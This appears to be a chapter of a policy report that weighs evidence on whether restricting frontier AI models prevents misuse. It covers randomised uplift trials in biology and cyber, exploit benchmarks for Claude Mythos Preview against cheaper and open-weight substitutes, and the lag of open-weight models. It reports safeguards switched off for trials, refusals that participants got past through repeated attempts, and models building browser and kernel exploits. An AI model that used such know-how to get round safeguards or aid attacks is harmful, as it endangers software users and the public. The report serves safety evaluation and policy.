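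Commey proposes that release records include four dates for every AI model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when any weights were published, and when each group could actually use it. These dates would help estimate the first three quantities. They would be of little use for estimating the harm from attackers who rely on easy access, even though opportunistic misuse had a large effect on the simulation's results. Estimating that harm requires evidence of what people without special skills can do with a model that they could not do before.

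## Randomised trials of what people can do with a model

The most direct way to learn what a model helps people do is to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and set everyone the same task. Researchers call the difference in performance "uplift", and they have measured it in biology, cybersecurity and several other fields. These trials are good evidence on whether a model could help someone do harm, but much weaker evidence on whether access to it needs to be restricted. This is because most trials compare the model with an internet search, and people without access to a frontier model usually have better tools than that.

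### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to groups, known as arms. The treatment arm gets the model, and the control arm usually gets the internet with AI tools blocked. If volunteers chose their own arm, those who chose AI might be more skilled or determined, and their success would be weak evidence of the model's effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the arms, so it provides the exogeneity that Tian and Pearl's bounds need and that real release decisions lack.

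The researchers also have to define success, and the people who judge the work should not know which arm it came from. In a pre-registered trial, the researchers file the main outcome, and often the planned analysis, in a public registry before they see any results. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and there is no real effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one result will be "significant" at the usual 5% level, and researchers who choose the main outcome afterwards can report that result as their main finding.

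Trials can report uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. A rise in success from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase but a difference of three percentage points. The difference matters more for expected harm, which depends on how many people succeed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early trials. OpenAI found at most a mild and non-significant gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and the think tank RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both trials judged written work, so neither could show how well people would do hands-on work.

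In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Participants had 156 hours and all the equipment they needed but hardly any instructions, so they had to work out for themselves which procedures to follow (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*).

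All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous topics) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had made them.

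The pre-registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet arm, a difference that fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. This second comparison deserves less weight because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

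Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit and a success rate two and a half times as high.

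### What a null result can rule out

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, and low rates reduce power by making differences harder to detect.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the true success rates without and with a model, p̄ their average, and n the number of people in each arm. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the difference p₁ − p₀ is at least about

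1.645 × √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n] + 0.84 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n]

The first term is the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. The second is a margin in case chance makes the observed difference smaller than the true one. With n = 77, p₀ = 6.6% and p₁ = 20%, the terms are 9.0 and 4.5 percentage points. Adding both to 6.6% gives 20.1%, so the models had to triple the success rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The table applies the same approximation to other effects.

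| True success rate with a model | Chance of detection with 77 people per arm | People per arm needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | about 810 |
| 13.2% (double) | 39% | about 250 |
| 20% | 79% | about 80 |
| 30% | 99% | about 33 |

If a model had doubled novices' success rate, the trial would have failed to detect the effect about six times in ten. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

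The trial's null result is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the models had no effect and that they raised the success rate to 20%. A null result would occur 95% of the time if the models had no effect and about 20% of the time if they had the large one, so the probability of the large effect should drop from 50% to 17%. If the alternative were a doubling of the success rate, its probability would drop only to 39%.

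A moderate effect may matter for a release decision. If 1,000 people attempted something with a 6.6% success rate, doubling that rate would mean 66 more successes. Where a single success could be catastrophic, a developer can't take a finding of no significant uplift to mean that harm stays below the limit. Such a finding also doesn't show that a restriction is needed.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

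The novices may have done poorly because they lacked manual skill, in which case better models may not help much. But if the models' answers misled them, the next generation of models could fix that problem.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task whose first step, choosing which materials to combine, is purely computational. In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people in the model arm had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill.

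According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

The true figure for the others may be lower, since people who chose well at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. But if it held for all 60 people who requested any materials, correct advice would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

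Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but only a repeat can show whether novices would follow the better advice correctly.

### Models that outscore the people using them

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

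The design was less strict than Active Site's. It randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. The multiplier also starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so assisted novices still got most answers wrong.

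The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, Hindustan Times reports that experts scored 22%, assisted novices 28% and the latest models alone 55 to 61%. Some of those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models available at the time of the trial.

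Developers rely heavily on benchmarks like this one, standard sets of questions with known answers, because they are quick to run on every new model. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its new open-weight model, Beam, scored 52% on the text-only virology questions, compared with 21% for human experts. Reflection AI adds that the test doesn't measure how much a model would improve a user's work in the laboratory. Many such tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, although the hardest ones still are.

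Hong and colleagues suggest that a model's high benchmark score may not lead to better performance by novices who use it, because experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

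Benchmark scores have tended to overstate what a novice can do with a model, but it would be risky to rely on that gap lasting. If novices fall short because they ask poor questions, software that lets the model plan and carry out the work itself may close the gap, at least for tasks on a computer.

### The cyber trial and the effect of refusals

RAND ran a comparable trial in cybersecurity for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

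The trial measured completion of three full attacks, and most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not significant. Hardly anyone in either group completed the two harder attacks, so those results provide little evidence for or against uplift. On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Novices benefited most at the start. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI giving them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

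Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with some safeguards in place, whereas Hong and colleagues had turned the safety classifiers off. The uplift from an unrestricted model could have been larger, but how much larger is unknown because no arm used the same models without refusals.

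In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and testing safeguards properly requires attackers who are trying to break them.

### Trials with experts and newer models

Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes one of the few trials with experts. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders then checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

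Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the Opus group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos group's average was well above the 1.8 failures Anthropic had set as the mark of a notable capability. Five runs in which Mythos worked as an agent, without a participant, averaged 4.0 failures, so having a person involved brought no measurable improvement here.

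Averages from groups this small are unreliable. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group using its successor. They had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which may explain part of the difference, and chance may explain the rest.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with a recent model, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear domain. One group planned without the model, a second planned with it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

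Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, cover at least 10% of the scoring range, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Yet experts rated 19 to 69% of the model's instructions, depending on the domain, as equal to an expert's or better, which is another example of the benchmark gap. The three conditions make false positives unlikely, but each one also makes it easier to miss a real effect.

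Amazon then trained the model to resist giving the kinds of help that had caused the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds. For that domain and threshold, withholding the model would have been unnecessary because these milder measures were enough.

### The comparison a release decision needs

A trial whose control group has only internet access measures how much a frontier model adds to a world without AI. It does not measure the model's marginal risk, which depends on the models people can already use. Anthropic similarly says it measures biological and chemical uplift against the tools available in 2023, "when AI models were much less capable".

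Reflection AI came closer to the right question by comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, in a trial with 20 novices. The two groups' mean scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but the difference was not significant, and a few people produced nearly all of it. Both medians were zero, so at least half of each group scored nothing. The trial was far too small and the task too hard for the comparison to show much.

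A trial that bore on necessity would have four arms:

1. the internet only
2. the best open-weight model
3. the frontier model with its safeguards
4. the frontier model without safeguards

Each arm should keep the tools of the arms before it, since someone with access to a frontier model can still download an open one. In the open-weight arm, the model should have its safeguards stripped out, because a determined user would remove them. The arms then allow several comparisons:

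| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model with internet only | How much harm people can already do with AI |
| Unsafeguarded frontier model with open-weight model | Whether unrestricted release would add to that harm |
| Safeguarded frontier model with open-weight model | Whether release with safeguards, the milder measure, would still add to it |
| Unsafeguarded frontier model with safeguarded one | How much the safeguards achieve |
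| Unsafeguarded frontier model with internet only | Total uplift, as in the wet-lab trial |

The third row matters most for a developer that wants to keep a model from the public altogether. The invented success rates below show why total uplift can't replace it.

| Situation | Internet only | Open-weight model | Frontier, safeguarded | Frontier, unsafeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good substitute exists | 7% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
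| The safeguards work | 7% | 12% | 13% | 30% |
| The safeguards fail | 7% | 12% | 28% | 30% |

Total uplift is 23 percentage points in every row. If a good substitute exists, even unrestricted release adds only one point, so restricting this model protects almost nobody. If the safeguards work, publishing the weights would add 18 points, but offering a hosted version would add only one. In that case, it may be necessary to keep the weights closed, but probably not to keep the public off the hosted version. Withholding the model entirely prevents much more uplift than keeping the weights closed only if the safeguards fail, because the hosted version would then add 16 points.

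Even in that case, the trial has ruled out only the safeguards it tested. Identity checks or a better filter might have been enough, and testing each would require its own trial arm. The open-weight model has also already raised the success rate to 12%, so if society would accept no more than 10%, no restriction on the frontier model can bring the rate down to an acceptable level.

Estimating harm from success rates also requires estimates of how many people would try and what would follow if they succeeded. Harm may not rise in proportion to success rates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

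### The cost of proving that safeguards are enough

No published trial described here compared an open-weight model with both safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions of a frontier model. One reason is that such a trial would have to be large. To show that a safeguarded model is acceptable, researchers have to show that it adds less than a stated amount to what people can do. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often fail to find one whether or not the safeguards work.

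Suppose that the true success rate is 12% both with the open-weight model and with the safeguarded frontier model, and the researchers want to rule out an increase of five points or more. For an 80% chance of doing so at the 5% level, they need about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.05² ≈ 520

people in each arm, or about 2,100 in all. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the wet-lab trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million in a commentary for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant, which would make a four-arm version cost $26 million. The real figure would be lower, because Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed. It would also be much cheaper to run such a trial on computer tasks, which need no laboratory.

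Researchers could need fewer participants if they measured outcomes that more people reach. The wet-lab trial's 6% completion rate was too low to reveal differences that appeared in the intermediate steps. The drawback is that the people who matter are those who finish an attack, and progress through the early steps may not lead to that.

### Whom to recruit

A trial's results apply to people like its participants. Novices stand in for what Commey calls opportunistic adversaries, so trials with novices are relevant to the opportunistic misuse that mattered so much in his simulation. They provide little evidence about state agencies or organised criminals. Gupta and colleagues deliberately recruited people with a little relevant education and excluded complete beginners and anyone with real expertise.

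Experts may be the more important group for the worst harms, because they start closer to success and may need less help to reach it. They are also harder to study. Righetti points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success on new research is harder to define than success on an established procedure. Anthropic's expert trial had 28 human participants across three arms, and companies still have to rely on judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judges that the model stays below its threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models.

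Even a well-chosen volunteer differs from an attacker. Participants in the wet-lab trial worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker might have months, money and accomplices, but would have to obtain the equipment and avoid detection. Some of these differences make the trial's success rates too low as estimates of a real attacker's success and others make them too high, and Righetti thinks it is not yet clear which effect is larger.

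The trials above also recruited people only for harmful or potentially harmful tasks, and none measured how much the same model would help defenders. A developer deciding whether to give defenders early access needs to know this too. A four-arm trial with software maintainers could measure it by counting the flaws they repair correctly, without most of the ethical difficulties.

### What volunteers may safely do

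Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and split the work into separate tasks, so no participant carried out the whole process. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing the results. Gupta and colleagues had participants write plans that nobody carried out, so the success rates they report are experts' guesses.

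Every such precaution makes the outcome researchers measure somewhat less like the harm a restriction is meant to prevent. The arm without safeguards is the hardest to justify, because it gives an unrestricted model to people the developer may barely know. Supervised premises and locked-down devices reduce the danger, but they also make the trial less representative of the unsupervised use that worries people.

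### How quickly results go out of date

Four new frontier models came out while the wet-lab trial was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by November Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made some of the errors that had held participants back. Righetti notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, far too little time for a trial that took four people more than a year to set up and run.

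Null results go out of date because models improve. A finding that mid-2025 models didn't help novices much is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and relying on it can make a new release look safer than it is. A finding that a model is dangerous also becomes a weaker reason to restrict that model as open-weight models catch up, so an old trial can make a restriction look more useful than it still is.

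Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers apply to each model in between. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model already released. As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if the release is reversible. For open weights, the trial has to come before release, and by the time it is finished, someone else may have published an equally good model.

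## Tests of whether other models can do the same

Restricting a frontier model prevents little harm if people can already do the same harm with another model. A milder measure, perhaps even open release, would leave harm at about the same level, so one adequate substitute is enough to refute the claim that the restriction is necessary. Researchers can give two models the same task and compare the results within days, while a trial with people takes months.

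Whether another model is an adequate substitute depends on the whole task and on who is doing it. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw in a computer system and confirm that it is real. An attacker then has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, while a defender has to write a patch. The success rates below are invented.

| Stage | Restricted model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
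| Find a flaw | 50% | 50% |
| Confirm that it is real | 90% | 60% |
| Build an exploit | 50% | 2% |
| Write a correct patch | 80% | 70% |

A novice who leaves everything to the model succeeds 22.5% of the time with the restricted model and 0.6% with the substitute. A defender succeeds 36% of the time with the restricted model and 21% with the substitute. An expert attacker who builds exploits by hand needs the model only for the first two stages, where the success rates are 45% and 30%. The substitute is therefore tolerable for the defender and the expert attacker, but almost worthless to the novice.

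### The evidence for Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Its evidence was mostly about exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

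They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. In an anecdote relevant to the novice in the table above, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

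Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that those reports existed in April. The figures also compared Mythos only with Anthropic's own models, leaving out other developers' models that could serve as substitutes.

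In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, added results from two new academic benchmarks and an updated one of Anthropic's own:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, together with the patch that fixed it. Mythos gained full control of the V8 process on 21 of them. No other model managed even one with the standard setup, and one managed two with proprietary supporting software.
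- **ExploitGym** covers 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each, with some security defences switched off. Mythos succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.
- **SCONE-bench** measures how much money a model can steal, in simulation, from faulty programs on a blockchain. Mythos took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model tested.

This is good evidence that in spring 2026 nobody could get comparable browser exploits from another model. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts, and software rather than a human judge scored the attacks. The evidence for other targets is weaker. On ExploitGym, a second model also built many exploits for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. That April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with both Mythos and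 OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Eight out of eight

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a start-up in Prague that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave cheaper models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take over a machine across a network. All eight models spotted it, including an open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

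A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder to find. Finding it requires recognizing that a number can become so large that the computer treats it as both too low and too high. One of the eight models worked out the full chain of errors, a second worked out part of it, and another classified the code as secure.

Fort concluded that a system like AISLE's, rather than the model inside it, provides most of the advantage in finding flaws. Others drew similar lessons from their own work. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) attributes the ability to find flaws largely to the software that directs a model, and Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* argues that defenders should prepare for everyone to have that ability.

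Critics raised three objections, and Fort had acknowledged much of the basis for them. The models received only the faulty function, sometimes with a hint, whereas Mythos had started from a whole project. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt told the models to consider how numbers wrap around, which is most of the answer. A commenter in the discussion under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the other models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

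After a reader's challenge, Fort tested six of the models for false positives by giving them both the faulty FreeBSD function and the patched one, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 trials, but also flagged the patched version in 12 of 18. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags all of those and two-thirds of the sound ones, only about one warning in 667 is right. The real rate is probably better, because recently patched code looks more suspicious than most, but a perfect detection score means little without the number of false alarms.

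The remaining objection was that none of the models built an attack. The FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker room for about 304 bytes, but the full attack needs more than 1,000. Mythos split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the cheaper models, none proposed that solution. Several suggested other solutions, which Fort considered plausible but did not test.

### A test with less help

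Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, repeated the exercise with fewer clues in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models each made eight attempts to find the same two flaws, first with the entire file and then with only the faulty function. Three were leading closed models of the time, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and two came from the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

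When given the whole file, no model explained either flaw completely correctly. The best results came from GPT-5.4, which identified the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in two of eight attempts, and from Qwen, which did about as well on OpenBSD in one attempt. Scores rose sharply when the models were given only the function containing the flaw. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained an important part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six.

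Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the flaws without extremely revealing hints. That conclusion is fair for whole files but too strong for single functions, at least for FreeBSD. Eight attempts are also very few. A model that finds a flaw on 5% of attempts will miss it eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but will almost certainly find it at least once in 100 attempts. Eight misses are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. An attacker with a cheap model can afford hundreds of attempts, but needs a way to discard the false alarms. For memory errors, a standard tool can often confirm whether the program really misused its memory.

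### AISLE's replies

Fort responded by building a scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that reads every file in a project without being told where to look. A cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds. Three of the models had also been tested earlier on patched and unpatched code, so their results can be compared.

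| The same three models, nine runs each way | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Raised a false alarm on the patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty function handed over | 9 | 4 |
| Scanner reading the whole file | 6 | 1 |

The scanner made the models more reliable, but with it they missed the flaw a third of the time. Fort then ran the scanner with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of warnings, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. The weekend's experiments cost under $100 in total.

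This answers much of the objection about isolated code, at least for simple flaws. But Fort's published results don't include a rediscovery of the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun by clearbluejar, used two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result, which is another reason to distrust results from only a few attempts.

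By the summer, Fort was claiming in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system equalled Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. Fort counted entries in the public register of confirmed flaws. For FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic had three each. In one OpenSSL release, AISLE had five and Anthropic one, which AISLE had also reported. The software's maintainers accepted these flaws as real, so they are better evidence than a rerun of a known case. But the counts depend on how hard each company looked, and many of Anthropic's findings were not yet public. AISLE's full system also includes its staff's expertise, which an attacker can't download.

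Mythos may even have been worse than most of its rivals at finding a type of web flaw that exposes one customer's data to another. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 on this task. The ranking is rough because a language model judged Mythos's answers, while fixed rules scored the others.

The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Fort accepts that Mythos was probably ahead at building exploits, and Semgrep's *Mythos: Bad Takes, Facts, and Fear* calls this the model's biggest advance. If both are right, AISLE's results help the case for the restriction as much as they hurt it, because defenders without Mythos had a decent substitute for finding flaws, while unskilled attackers had none for building exploits. The restriction did much less against experts who could already write exploits and only needed more flaws.

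### What a fair test would hold equal

The tests disagree largely because they set different tasks.

| Test | Code supplied | Help | End product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, by Carlini and colleagues | A whole project, with each copy of the model starting on a different file | Tools to run and debug the program | A bug report with a demonstration attack |
| Cheaper models, by Fort | One function | Context and some hints | A written analysis |
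| Five models, by Semgrep | One file, or one function | The knowledge that it contains a flaw | The faulty function and an explanation |
| Scanner, by Fort | Every file | Prompts written for this type of flaw, and text search | A ranked list of suspected flaws |

In a fair test, every model would get the same code base, hints, tools and budget, and would have to produce the same end product. The test would include both sound and faulty code, so that false alarms count. It would also include the restricted model, Mythos, which AISLE's and Semgrep's tests in April left out.

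A test can compare models on an equal budget by giving each the same number of attempts or the same amount of money. Equal attempts show which model is better, but for a release decision it is usually better to equalize money, because that shows what an attacker can achieve. A model that costs a hundredth as much then gets a hundred times as many attempts. It is also usually better to test each model with the tools that suit it best, because real attackers will use those, although identical tools would isolate the model's contribution.

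None of these comparisons tests several models at equal cost on the task that worried Anthropic, which is finding a flaw in unexamined code and turning it into a working exploit. ExploitBench comes closest, with an identical setup for each model and automatic scoring, but it starts from a known flaw.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight substitute may refuse some requests, but users can often remove its refusals, and nobody can withdraw it. Analysts therefore pay special attention to how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. They usually find the earlier closed model whose score an open-weight model matches and count the months between the two releases.

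In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. AISI also ran simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a combined index of cyber tests.

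The gap is smaller for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared scores on general benchmarks in December and found China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Analysis | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
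| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare that open-weight progress had made the debate over Mythos moot, but given this gap, it was too early to call the restriction pointless on those grounds.

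GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the April jump, and AISI warned that its figures on the lag didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos. If the earlier pace had held, they would have matched it between August and early November. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available between late November 2026 and May 2027.

The gap in exploit-building appears to be closing. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than exploiting unknown flaws, as Mythos did, because a fix shows where the flaw is. But the exploits were complete attacks, and anyone can download GLM-5.3, so exploit-building is a weaker reason to restrict Mythos-level models in December than it was in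 April.

### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

A restriction can delay an attacker by less or more than the six months between release dates, because theft can shorten the wait and a lack of computing power can lengthen it.

The wait is also shorter if someone gets round the safeguards on a rival's hosted model, or if the open-weight model catches up on the relevant task before it catches up on average. Fort's results suggest that open-weight models had already caught up at finding simple flaws when Mythos was announced.

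Running an open-weight model can require a lot of computing hardware. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points lower. An attacker can instead rent access from a company that hosts the model, but that company can monitor the attacker or cut off access. Even with the model, an attacker may need weeks to build something like AISLE's scanner around it.

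Raschka's comparison may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed ones. It includes only closed models that the public can use, and a developer may have had a stronger model for months before announcing it.

### When a rival releases first

Some developers have written the substitution argument into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which protections a model needs at each level of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it must announce any change it makes. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

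Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model with a good substitute could not reach it.

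The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one developer at one moment, since holding back a model that has a good substitute protects almost nobody. But risk accumulates across releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and the problem is worse because each release also raises the baseline for the next. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to pose up to 10% more risk than the other's latest. The risk could nearly double after seven releases and grow almost sevenfold after 20. OpenAI's conditions slow this down, but a rule to stay somewhat safer than the least careful rival still lets that rival lower everyone's standards.

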